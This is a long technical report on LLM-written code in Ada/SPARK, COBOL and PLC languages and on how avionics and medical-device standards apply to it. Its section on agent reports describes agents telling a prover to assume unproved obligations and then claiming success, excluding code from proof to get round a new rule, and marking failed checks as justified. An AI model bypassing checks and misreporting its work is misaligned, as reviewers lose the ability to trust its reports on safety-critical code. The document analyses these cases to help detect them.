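| Study | Task | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues | Writing and repairing code | Python for writing, Java for repairs |
| Gros and Devanbu | Finding lines that need changes | Python |
| Lin and colleagues | Revising code | Results compared by task and model, not by language |
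| Siddiq and colleagues | Writing secure code | Python, plus projects in several languages |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | Writing code | Python |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | Classifying faults | C and C++ |

Models' confidence varies by language. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured how predictable models found 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects. Java was among the most predictable languages and shell was among the least. But code can be predictable just because its language requires many routine declarations, so these results don't show which languages models get right more often.

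*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares models' confidence with their accuracy in common and rare programming languages. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages, with 1,000 questions on COBOL and 118 on Ada. The models stated their confidence in each answer. They also compared pairs of questions and chose the one they were more confident about, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking with methods used to rate chess and video game players. The study measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

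The study reports that models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, while in Python and JavaScript they tended to be better calibrated or even underconfident. This may be because models state about the same confidence in every language, which would make them more overconfident where they are less accurate, as in the invented example above. The study does not settle whether the effect is purely statistical.

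Its statistics also have problems. The main correlations use the difference between the two kinds of confidence, not overconfidence as defined above, and that difference grows as accuracy rises. The results for 37 languages and for six models are identical, including a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. A correlation of that size cannot have such a low p-value with only six data points, so the figures for the models look like a copying error.

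The researchers repeated the test on generated code in eight languages, including Ada. They describe the effect as much weaker for code than for multiple-choice questions, although the two correlations are close (0.73 and 0.78). They don't give a separate figure for Ada. The study is therefore some evidence that older models overrate their knowledge of COBOL, but it provides very little evidence on whether a model can tell when its own Ada or COBOL program is wrong.

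No published study appears to measure calibration for PLC code, or to report separate calibration figures for generated Ada or COBOL. Nor does any appear to test how often a model adds a warning, or declines, when asked for code in these languages. The Python results can't substitute for these measurements, because scarce training data might affect calibration in different ways. It might make a model's probabilities less certain, which would be a useful warning, or the model might still assign high probability to code that wrongly follows Python conventions.

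Python experiments show that giving a model permission to decline may not be enough to make it do so. Rathnasuriya and Yang told four models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". The prompt set a high penalty for mistakes and none for declining, but the models still tended to write code. In one case, OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number was the difference of two squares and wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares. Signals taken before a model started writing were weak, with most ranking scores between 0.52 and 0.62, so a warning based on the request alone would often be wrong.

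A direct test for COBOL would be fairly easy to run because COBOLEval's problems also exist in Python, as part of HumanEval. Researchers could ask a current model to solve each problem in both languages, record its confidence before compiling any code, and compare the expected calibration error (ECE) in each. CycleBench's hidden tests would allow a similar experiment in Structured Text, though without matching Python tasks.

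### Tests that a model writes for its own code

A test includes a prediction of what the program should output. Chen and colleagues checked these predictions on 24 CycleBench tasks. Eight models each wrote a set of tests for every task, 192 sets in all. Of these, 48 were missing or invalid, and six contained an input that kept the reference program from finishing. The researchers ran the reference program on the other 138 sets and compared its outputs with the models' predictions.

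The model predicted the correct output for 2,242 of 2,673 scans (83.88%), but only 75 of the 138 test sets were entirely correct. CycleGen, which uses such tests to choose among five programs, rejected a correct program in 21 cases because a faulty one had passed more of the model's tests. The tests still helped overall, correcting 49 results and spoiling 10 compared with taking the first program that passed the compiler check.

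Correct tests can also be too weak. Chen and colleagues made 50 small changes to the reference programs, such as altering a comparison or a logical operator. Test sets that had accepted the original program rejected the altered one in 99 of 135 trials (73%) and missed the fault in the rest.

CycleGen has the model write the tests first, in a separate session, and hides them while it writes the code. This stops the model from fitting the code to the tests, but the same model reads the same requirement both times. If it misreads the requirement, the code and the tests can both contain the mistake, as the code and the properties did in PLCWorld's gripper example.

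A model's own tests are better at catching mistakes about the language than mistakes about the requirement, because the compiler and the running program apply the language's real rules. In the COBOL fee example, if the model overlooked that COBOL drops extra digits by default, its test would check for 1.28, the program would produce 1.27, and the test would fail. But if the model misread the requirement and took it that the bank wanted the extra digits dropped, its test would check for 1.27 and pass. These tests are therefore worth running in a rare language, but they can't confirm that the model has interpreted the requirement correctly.

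When an agent's code passes the agent's own tests, that may be weak evidence that the code is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents that add features to a program in stages. When an agent's last test run had passed, its work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% when the last run had failed. After a stage that failed the hidden tests, agents did not notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of the following stages.

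### What agents say when they finish

Philipp describes an agent at secunet that was writing a post-quantum encryption algorithm in SPARK. When it could not prove some of the obligations, it told the prover to accept them as true and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped doing it but began to exclude code from the proof in many places instead. Some exclusions are legitimate, for example around network connections, so secunet could not ban them outright and relies on people to review them.

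The agent that translated a drone service for AdaCore did something similar when it marked failed checks as justified. AdaCore describes this as a common way for agents to get around problems they can't solve. AdaCore does not say the agent claimed to have completed the proof, and the marks were visible in the code.

An agent can falsely report success because it saw no sign of a problem, or because it saw a failure and left it out of the report. The final message looks the same in both cases, so an investigator needs a log of the tool output the agent received.

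| What the log shows | What the agent reports | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Every check passed, but the code is wrong | Success | Ignorance |
| No relevant check ran | Success | A claim without evidence |
| A check failed and the agent bypassed it | Success, with no mention of the bypass | Misreporting |
| A check failed and the agent bypassed it | Success, with the bypass explained | Disclosure of incomplete work |

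By this test, secunet's case looks like misreporting, because GNATprove's output had identified the obligations it could not prove. But a log can't show why the agent didn't report them. The agent may have treated a clean result from the prover as the goal, or it may not have understood SPARK well enough to distinguish an assumed fact from a proved one. The second explanation is more plausible for a rare language than for Python.

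To help separate these explanations, researchers could show the same model the finished code in a new session and ask which statements GNATprove had proved. If it correctly identified the assumptions, ignorance of SPARK would be an unlikely explanation. They could also repeat the original task with an instruction to list everything left unproved. If the agent then listed the assumptions, it must have had the information all along. *Truthgate* (2026) compares reports with a record that the agent can't edit. In its 36 runs on impossible Python tasks, a small model never hid a failure it had seen.

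Larger studies suggest that models often submit faulty code without detecting the fault. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined the first attempts of ten models and found that 59% of failures came after all tests had passed on the agent's own machine, with individual models ranging from 47% to 77%. These agents had no failing tests when they submitted their work, though some might have suspected a problem for other reasons.

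Many false reports claim more than the agent's evidence supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 claims, 69.3% of those it studied, as overstating success. In one case, an agent had to give database tables the same indexes whether they were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key. The agent had treated the two passing tests as proof of something they didn't cover, rather than hiding a failed test.

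Neither study gives a rate for Ada, COBOL or PLC code. Ignorance could well be more common in languages where agents have weaker tests and less knowledge, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### What a useful warning would contain

A useful warning would name the language version and the target compiler or controller. It would list the checks that ran, their results and any checks the agent skipped or bypassed. It would also identify the doubtful lines, state the assumption behind each one and suggest a way to test it. A general warning that generated code may contain errors doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look, because it applies to every program.

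For the COBOL fee, such a warning could state that the specification doesn't mention rounding, that the code drops the third decimal place, and that a balance of 10.20 would show the difference. For a motor controller, it could state that the code is written for a stop input that is true while nobody is pressing the button. Neither warning needs a percentage, but if a model gives one, a team should compare it with the model's record on similar programs in the same language.

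A calibrated percentage could help a team decide how much to review. If p is the chance that a program is correct, review is worthwhile, in the simplest case, when:

(1 − p) × cost of a fault > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs €100 and would find any fault. The team should then review every program for which the model's confidence is below 90% if a fault would cost €1,000, or below 99.99% if it would cost €1 million. To show with 95% statistical confidence that programs rated at least 99.99% fail no more than once in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 of them without a failure, but CycleBench has only 301 tasks. For code that could injure someone, reviewers can therefore use the model's confidence to decide where to look first, but not to justify skipping a review.

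This is one reason to rely mainly on checks from outside the model, such as the published test data and independent software that exposed secunet's two defects. Philipp's main lesson is that an agent is only as trustworthy as its feedback is strong, and that it will get around a weak check if that is the easier way to pass. Siddiq and colleagues found that running functional tests before judging security improved calibration on their 100 Python tasks, while changing the prompt helped little. When they used the models' confidence to choose which programs to repair, the repairs removed few vulnerabilities and often broke working code.

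Outside checks also have gaps. Compilers and provers cannot detect that a specification omits rounding, and many plants and banks have no second program for comparison. In these cases, an agent that listed its assumptions would be useful even if its confidence percentages were useless. The list would still need checking, since the agent might leave something out. In SPARK, a script outside the agent's control could find every assumption, justified check and section excluded from the proof, and a person could then approve or reject each one.

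## How DO-178C applies to avionics code written by a model

Civil aviation authorities approve aircraft software based on recorded checks. Most developers organise those checks around DO-178C, a standard that RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe completed in 2011, long before LLMs could write useful code. A team that uses an LLM to write avionics code therefore has to work out how the existing rules apply.

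The two main regulators, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), both recognise DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply with airworthiness rules. The FAA does so in *AC 20-115D* and EASA in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). A developer can use another method if it provides equivalent safety and the regulator approves it.

### From failure severity to evidence

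Safety engineers work out the worst effect a failure of the software could have. The severity of that effect determines the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines which objectives the team must meet. The team has to produce evidence for each objective, such as a review record or a test result.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence | Structural coverage |
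|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, or serious injuries | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major: much less safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

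*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same numbers of objectives as the table. The table also fits *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that set out the reasoning behind DO-178C level by level. In that study, Level B adds seven objectives to Level C's and requires independence for 13 more.

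The biggest increase in required checks is between Levels D and C. At Level D, the team checks the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and tests the finished program against them. DO-178C doesn't require anyone to review Level D code line by line, whether a person or a model wrote it. From Level C upwards, it adds low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from, and checks on the source code itself, including a comparison with its requirements.

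### Traceability and independence

Take an invented function that warns pilots of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The aircraft has two stall sensors, and suppose that the safety assessment has put the function at Level A. Its requirements, code and tests form a chain:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew of a stall in flight |
| High-level requirement | In flight, sound the warning when either sensor reports a stall |
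| Low-level requirement | Set `Warning` to true if `Left_Stall` or `Right_Stall` is true and `Airborne` is true; otherwise set it to false |
| Code | `Warning := (Left_Stall or Right_Stall) and Airborne;` |
| Tests | Inputs and expected results worked out from the requirements |

The team links requirements, code and tests in both directions, so an auditor can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) notes that code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works.

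When an objective requires independence, the person who wrote an item can't check it. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that the committee wanted independence to stop a single misreading of a requirement from affecting both the design and its verification. For tests against low-level requirements, the committee accepted two ways to divide the work. One person can write the requirements and the code if somebody else writes the tests, or write the requirements and the tests if somebody else writes the code. This objective requires independence only at Levels A and B, so at Level C the same person may write both the code and its tests.

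### A coverage example

Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the team to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

The decision in the stall warning has the form (A OR B) AND C, where A is the left sensor, B the right sensor and C is true in flight. A single test runs the statement. Two tests, TFT and FFT, are enough for decision coverage, since the first turns the warning on and the second leaves it off. But a faulty program that ignored the right sensor would pass both. MC/DC needs four tests:

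| Test | A: left sensor | B: right sensor | C: in flight | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | true | false | true | on |
| FFT | false | false | true | off |
| FTT | false | true | true | on |
| TFF | true | false | false | off |

TFT and FFT differ only in A but give different results, which shows that A affects the result independently. FFT and FTT show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show it for C. A program that ignored the right sensor would now fail FTT. Testing all eight combinations of three conditions would be easy, but ten conditions have 1,024 combinations. MC/DC typically needs about 11 tests for ten conditions.

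The tests have to come from the requirements. If running all the tests leaves some code unexercised, either a test is missing or the code does something no requirement calls for.

### Where a generated function runs into trouble

Now suppose that the engineer gives a model a looser requirement: "In flight, sound the warning when the stall sensors detect a stall." The model writes this:

```ada
if Left_Stall and Right_Stall and Airborne then
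   Count := Integer'Min (Count + 1, 3);
else
   Count := 0;
end if;
Warning := (Count = 3);
```

The warning now sounds only after both sensors have reported a stall for three cycles in a row. Requiring both sensors and waiting three cycles are each reasonable ways to prevent false alarms, but the engineers wanted either sensor to be enough, and nobody asked for a delay.

Traceability should expose the delay, because no requirement mentions a counter. The team can delete the counter or write a new requirement for it. Since that requirement would not come from a higher-level one, DO-178C would call it a derived requirement, and the team would have to pass it to the safety engineers, who may decide that three cycles is too long. But an agent told to clear the finding could write the missing requirement itself. The records would then look complete, although the requirement would only describe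 what the code already did.

Gaps in requirements are not unusual. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes software, developed to Level B objectives, that steers a drone away from other aircraft. The team wrote the requirements in a formal language and used the tool Alloy to search for counterexamples. Alloy found a case in which the system detected a threat but took no avoiding action. One requirement did not specify when to start a manoeuvre, and another did not specify which threat to handle first. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements. A model coding from the original requirements might have filled the gaps with plausible guesses.

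The misreading of "the stall sensors" is harder to catch if the same model writes the tests. The condition in the generated code also needs four tests for MC/DC: TTT, FTT, TFT and TTF. A model that requires both sensors to agree will specify a warning only for TTT. If each test lasts three cycles, all four pass and the coverage is complete. The expected results for FTT and TFT are wrong, because the warning should sound in both cases, but coverage shows only that the tests exercised the code.

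At Levels A and B, the independence rule should prevent this. But DO-178C was written with people in mind, and a second session with the same model is a poor substitute for a second person, as PLCWorld's gripper example showed. Another company's model might make different mistakes, but it could also make some of the same ones, since both models learned from much of the same public text. The safest division of work under the existing rule is for an engineer to write the low-level requirements and tests and for the model to write only the code.

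Code that no engineer can explain causes trouble at the review. A reviewer will want to know, for example, why a delay is three cycles and not two. The model can give a plausible reason when asked, but it would be composing that reason afterwards, and no engineer made the decision. Somebody may also have to change the code many years later, when the model is no longer available. If the reason isn't in the requirements or the design records, the reviewer should reject the code. Replacing it takes less work than it used to because an agent can quickly write a simpler version.

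An agent can also write code faster than people can review it. If it writes 6,000 lines in a day and a careful reviewer covers 150 lines an hour, the review will take 40 hours, and by then the agent could have written several times as much again. Repetitive code, such as the copied encryption logic at secunet, makes this worse because every copy needs checking. A team that can't slow the agent down will be tempted to skim. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a study of LLMs in safety-critical engineering, identifies this kind of over-reliance as a risk, along with rejecting the tools without good reason.

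### Generated C++ and the MISRA rules

DO-178C also requires teams to define and follow coding standards. For C++, many teams use the MISRA guidelines. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ implementations of popular checksum algorithms that were "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number used to detect whether data has changed in transit, and avionics software uses them often. Umer checked each answer with PC-lint Plus, a commercial analysis tool.

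| Chatbot | Lines of code | MISRA violations | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | Failed with 2 errors |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Succeeded |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Succeeded with 2 warnings |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Succeeded |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Succeeded with 3 warnings |

None of the answers complied. The most common violation (44 cases) was an automatic conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, which can turn a negative value into a large positive one. Another 27 violations involved variables that never changed but lacked the `const` label that prevents changes.

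The totals overstate the problem in the code that would fly. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 16 were in two lines of example test code, and 12 of those came from a single list of test values. Only two were in the checksum functions. One broke an advisory rule, and ChatGPT fixed the other when Umer pointed it out.

The chatbots tested date from early 2025 or before, and each made one attempt at one request. They also chose different algorithms, so the ranking means little. An agent that could run PC-lint Plus would probably have removed most of the violations before anyone saw them, and a team needs such a tool for human-written code anyway. Following coding rules is one of the easier parts of DO-178C for a model, because a program can check most of the rules. The stall warning that waits for both sensors could still satisfy every MISRA rule after translation into C++.

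### Whether it matters who wrote the code

Supporters of generated code can reply that certifiers judge the evidence, not the author. If the requirements are right, the reviews are complete and the tests pass with full coverage, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code.

The text of DO-178C gives this argument considerable support. Pothon reports that the committee had instructions to keep the standard's objectives independent of any particular technology. Holloway and Graydon point out that applicants may, with the authority's approval, replace the activities DO-178C describes with others, as long as they meet the objectives. A test of the finished program also gives the same result whoever wrote it. Conventional code generators are already common. Zrelli and colleagues, for instance, used Simulink Embedded Coder to generate their drone's code from design models.

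Authorship matters for independence, which DO-178C requires for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A. It isn't clear who the author of generated code is. If an engineer writes the request, accepts the answer and then reviews it, a strict certifier could reasonably treat that as an engineer reviewing their own work. Having a second engineer review the code would avoid the dispute.

The standard itself also has a weakness. When Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that meeting the objectives makes software safe enough, they often found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be sufficient. Confidence in DO-178C therefore rests partly on experience with code written by people or conventional generators. Reviews may work well partly because a programmer who misreads a requirement tends to write confused code, whereas a model can misread one and still write neat code.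 Nobody appears to have tested whether DO-178C reviews find as many faults in a model's code as in a person's. Researchers could test this fairly simply by planting known faults in both kinds of code and giving them to the same reviewers.

The argument is therefore sound when people supply the requirements, expected test results and reviews, and the model supplies only code. It gets weaker with each piece of evidence the model writes, because certifiers would then be judging the code by evidence from the same model that wrote it.

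### When a team has to qualify the tool

AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that a team must qualify any tool that automates, removes or reduces a process if nobody verifies the tool's output. The team then gathers evidence about the tool instead of about each result. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool.

DO-178C sorts tools under three criteria, based on the harm a tool error could do. The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The levels below follow the mapping published by EASA, and the examples show how an LLM could fall under each criterion.

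| Criterion | Example with an LLM | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool could put an error into the airborne software | It writes code that nobody checks | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to drop other work | It reviews the code, and the team drops some tests as a result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
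| 3: the tool could miss an error | It reviews the code in place of a person | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If the team reviews and tests every line of the generated stall warning code as it would a new colleague's, it doesn't have to qualify the LLM, because it isn't relying on the LLM to be correct. Teams usually treat compilers in much the same way, testing the compiled program instead of qualifying the compiler. If the team stops reviewing the code because the model is nearly always right, it is relying on the model, which at Level A would then have to be qualified to TQL-1.

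No LLM is likely to reach that level soon. To qualify a tool, the team has to define what it should do and show that it does. A conventional generator has a limited input language, so its developers can specify the code each element should produce. An LLM accepts any request in ordinary language, so there is no complete list of correct outputs to test against. Good results on 1,000 sample requests would be statistical evidence about similar requests, but they wouldn't guarantee correct code for the next one.

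The same request can also produce different code each time, because the model picks each token partly at random. Keeping the settings and hardware fixed can remove much of this variation, but repeatable output may still be wrong. A small change in the wording of a requirement could also produce a very different program.

Updates are another difficulty. If a qualified tool changes, DO-330 requires the team to analyze the effects, and according to Zietsman the team must then renew the affected parts of the qualification. Even if only the tool's environment changes, the team must show that the new one is equivalent. The provider of an online model may replace it several times during one aircraft project. A team could avoid this by keeping its own copy of an open model, though the copy would gradually fall behind newer models. The team would also have to repeat the qualification for its next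 aircraft, at least formally, since AdaCore stresses that qualification applies only to a specific project. Until a tool has been qualified for a project, its supplier can at most call it "qualifiable".

Charrier raised similar concerns in *AI-Based Tooling* (2026), at a workshop in June 2026. Charrier, who works for Wind River, a supplier of aircraft operating systems, asked how developers had trained a model and whether anyone could estimate its rates of false alarms and missed errors or explain its decisions. Charrier concluded that people must stay involved until the qualification standard changes, but also suggested using AI to work out what existing code does and write requirements for it. That could save a lot of time on old software, but somebody has to check the requirements against what the aircraft needs, because otherwise they will only confirm what the code already does.

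Qualifying the tools that check an LLM's output is more practical than qualifying the LLM itself. A coverage analyser or a prover has a narrow job that its developers can specify and test, and it usually needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4. The provider can then change the LLM as often as it likes, as long as the generated code still goes through the same checks.

### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets a team use mathematical proof as evidence. AdaCore explains that proof can replace some reviews, analyses and tests if the method is sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. Nearly all the verification objectives are candidates for proof. The main exception is testing on the target hardware, which the team still has to do.

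For the stall warning, a SPARK programmer could write the low-level requirement as a postcondition:

```ada
Post => Warning = ((Left_Stall or Right_Stall) and Airborne)
```

GNATprove would reject the generated version with the counter, because `Warning` is false when only one sensor reports a stall. It would accept the correct line, and that proof covers all eight input combinations, while the MC/DC tests cover four. The team could then ask to leave out the tests based on that requirement, but it would have to qualify GNATprove for this use because nobody would be checking the tool's results another way.

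Proof suits generated code well because a prover checks a large amount of code as strictly as a small amount. But a person still has to write or review the contract. If the model had written `Left_Stall and Right_Stall` in both the contract and the code, the proof would have succeeded. A proof replaces tests only for the properties it covers. For example, the Silver proof of secunet's SSH software could not have justified dropping the test that found key data in the wrong order.

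DO-178C's tests concern the compiled program, so the team also needs evidence that what GNATprove proved about the source code still holds after compilation. AdaCore suggests running the integration tests twice, once with the contracts checked at run time and once without, and showing that the results are the same. This gives some confidence, but only for the inputs tested.

EASA also advises teams to consider run-time protection against errors in Level A and B software, because static analysis alone may not be enough. A team might therefore keep code that handles overflow safely even if GNATprove had ruled overflow out, in case a hardware fault corrupted a value. AdaCore acknowledges that the industry has fairly little experience with replacing tests by proof, so a developer should agree any plan to do so with the regulator early.

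### What regulators have published by late 2026

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have issued rules specifically for LLMs that write airborne code. The clearest statement is in a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of aviation authorities, which covers AI tools in approved aviation organisations generally. EASA says a tool may not need qualification if a team fully and independently verifies its output, but a team that relies on unverified output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

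DO-178C and DO-330 already apply this principle to other tools. EASA extends it to AI, but the paper describes the agency's approach and is not a binding rule. It also does not specify what counts as independent. A company could argue that a second model verifies the first one's output independently, and EASA has not yet said whether it would agree.

The FAA's public documents are less specific. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) governs the agency's own employees and contractors, not aircraft manufacturers, and had a cancellation date of March 2026. In a report to RTCA, the FAA (2025) listed a possible revision of AC 20-115D, but in connection with a planned document on commercial and open-source software and on using a program's service history as evidence. A revision could also address generated code.

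The standards bodies are discussing AI more broadly. According to RTCA's *PMC Summary* (2026), members held a productive AI workshop in November 2025. The FAA missed it because of the US government shutdown, and members planned a follow-up with the agency for January. RTCA had also met with SAE, another standards body, to avoid overlap in their work on AI and aviation safety. These meetings don't appear to have produced any new qualification rules for coding tools yet.

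Most of the published work concerns AI that operates on the aircraft or in ground systems, such as a neural network that recognises runways. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third edition of its guidance in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ED-324, a planned standard for developing and certifying products that contain AI, and Zietsman gives its target date as December 2026. The FAA sets out its plans in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

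These documents concern AI that runs on the aircraft, not tools that write code. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists the typical questions about onboard AI: which data developers trained it on, how it behaves in conditions missing from that data, and what happens after retraining. None of these questions applies to the finished stall warning, because it contains no neural network and engineers can trace every result to a line of code, even if an LLM wrote that line.

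A company that finds DO-178C unsuitable for generated code could propose its own means of compliance for a particular aircraft. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024) proposes a slower route for changes across the industry, in which working groups would assess other standards against 20 criteria. A joint task force distilled these criteria from the aims of DO-178C and its hardware counterpart. It did not intend regulators to use them on individual projects, so someone would first have to write a public standard for developing software with LLMs.

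No certified avionics project appears to have disclosed that an LLM wrote airborne code for it. This is only weak evidence that none has used one, because developers show their plans and records to the regulator but seldom publish them. The closest public examples are far from certification. Zrelli and colleagues followed DO-178C's Level B objectives for their drone software, but they used a conventional code generator and did not complete the integration phase. AdaCore's agent wrote a drone service in SPARK, but as a trial of the method and not for an aircraft undergoing approval.

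## Medical devices and industrial safety functions: what the standards ask of generated code

Makers of medical devices and industrial safety systems also grade software by the harm it could cause, but their standards differ from DO-178C in how they treat authors, reviewers and tools. The main software standard for medical devices is IEC 62304. The version in force, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), combines the 2006 text with an amendment. It covers developing and maintaining the software but not validating the finished device, which must also meet other standards.

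### How possible harm sets the class

IEC 62304 assigns software to safety Class A if it can't injure anyone, Class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Its *Amendment 1* (2015) made the classification depend on risk, so a manufacturer may now consider protection outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits the flow from a pump. If that protection reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the software can go into Class A.

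When classifying software, the manufacturer has to assume that it will fail, with a probability of 1, so arguing that the model that wrote a program rarely makes mistakes can't put the program in a lower class. But the manufacturer can divide the software into parts with different classes if it can show that a fault in one part won't affect another. For example, the code that controls a pump's dose might be in Class C and the code that sets the screen's brightness in Class A.

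The table is based on a simplified summary by MathWorks, which sells development tools.

| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write software requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design the architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |
| Verify each unit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test the units together | No | Yes | Yes |

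All three classes also need tests of the complete software, control over changes and a process for handling faults.

Unlike DO-178C, IEC 62304 sets no target for structural coverage and lets the manufacturer decide who performs each task. An engineer could therefore have the same model write the code and its tests without breaking an independence rule. Such rules exist to prevent the code and its tests from misreading a requirement in the same way. That error is just as likely in a medical device as in avionics, so a careful manufacturer would separate the two jobs anyway.

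### Whether generated code is software of unknown provenance

Most devices contain software that the manufacturer didn't write, such as an operating system. IEC 62304 calls it SOUP, short for "software of unknown provenance". An item can qualify in either of two ways:

- It already exists, is generally available, and nobody developed it for the device.
- Somebody developed it earlier, and adequate records of how they did so are not available.

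The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, explains that SOUP takes on the safety class of the software around it. The manufacturer must specify what it requires from the item, test that the item meets those requirements, and check that the device provides what the item needs to run, such as enough memory. It must also record the version and monitor fault reports. But it doesn't have to produce a detailed design of an operating system another company wrote.

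A function that a model writes on request for a particular pump does not appear to meet the definition of SOUP, because it did not exist beforehand, was never generally available, and was written for the device. The Johner Institute makes a similar argument about linkers, the tools that join compiled pieces of a program. It argues that a linker's output isn't SOUP because it did not already exist. The label is still tempting for generated code because nobody can fully reconstruct how a model arrived at a function, so its provenance is unknown in the everyday sense.

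The SOUP rules would also help little here, because a generated function has no supplier who publishes its faults and no other users who might find them. The better reading is that new generated code is the manufacturer's own and needs the same design, verification and records as code written by an employee. BioT, a contractor, likewise treats the output of coding assistants as conventional software under IEC 62304.

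Some cases are less clear. If the generated code calls a public library, that library is SOUP, and the manufacturer has to find out which version the code uses. A model might also reproduce a public library's code from its training data without naming the library. The copy could contain a known security flaw, but nobody would connect the copy with the library's published warnings.

Old prototypes are another difficult case. Suppose a doctor used an LLM two years ago to write a program that analyses heart signals, and kept no records. A manufacturer could argue that part of the program meets the second definition of SOUP, but not the whole program, because IEC added a note in 2015 that a device's software system cannot itself be claimed as SOUP.

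Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) proposes keeping an AI-generated prototype and building a checked layer around it. The layer rejects bad inputs, catches crashes and checks that outputs fall within expected limits. The manufacturer then adds requirements, a risk analysis and tests. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, argues that compliance comes from the evidence around the code rather than the code itself.

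That describes the standard fairly, but the layer would not be enough for Class C. An output can be within its limits and still be wrong for the patient, and the manufacturer would still need a detailed design of the code inside. Innolitics's example, a heart-failure detector, is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how many faults the method would catch. StarFish Medical, another contractor, has a stricter rule that developers should discard generated code they don't understand, even if it works.

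### A second edition that is still a draft

The second edition of IEC 62304 did not appear in August 2026, although some trade sites had told manufacturers to prepare for it then. Critical Software, for instance, advertised readiness assessments by saying that little time remained before August. The Serbian standards body's page, ISS's *Health software*, lists the second edition as an unpublished project, with a working draft approved for registration as a committee draft. This is an early stage, and national committees still have to comment and vote on later versions.

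The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was preparing a second. The institute expected no final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029, although the IEC's forecast was October 2028. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated on 22 October 2026, still described the new edition as a draft and noted that the US regulator recognises edition 1.1.

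The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would extend the standard to all health software and replace the three classes with two levels. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I would replace Class A and Level II would replace Classes B and C. Members of the German committee have discussed letting manufacturers keep the distinction between B and C within Level II, so the change may have less effect than it seems.

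None of this is likely to settle how manufacturers should treat coding models. According to *Medical device software*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the draft's scope includes health software that contains AI but excludes the validation of software tools used to design medical devices. A planned annex on AI concerns AI inside the product and adds no mandatory requirements.

### What the FDA requires of coding tools

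The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In September 2025 it issued guidance on "computer software assurance", a way of matching the amount of checking to the risk. On 3 February 2026 it replaced that guidance with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which covers software that a manufacturer uses to make devices or run its quality system. The new guidance expressly gives no recommendations on verifying or validating the software in the device.

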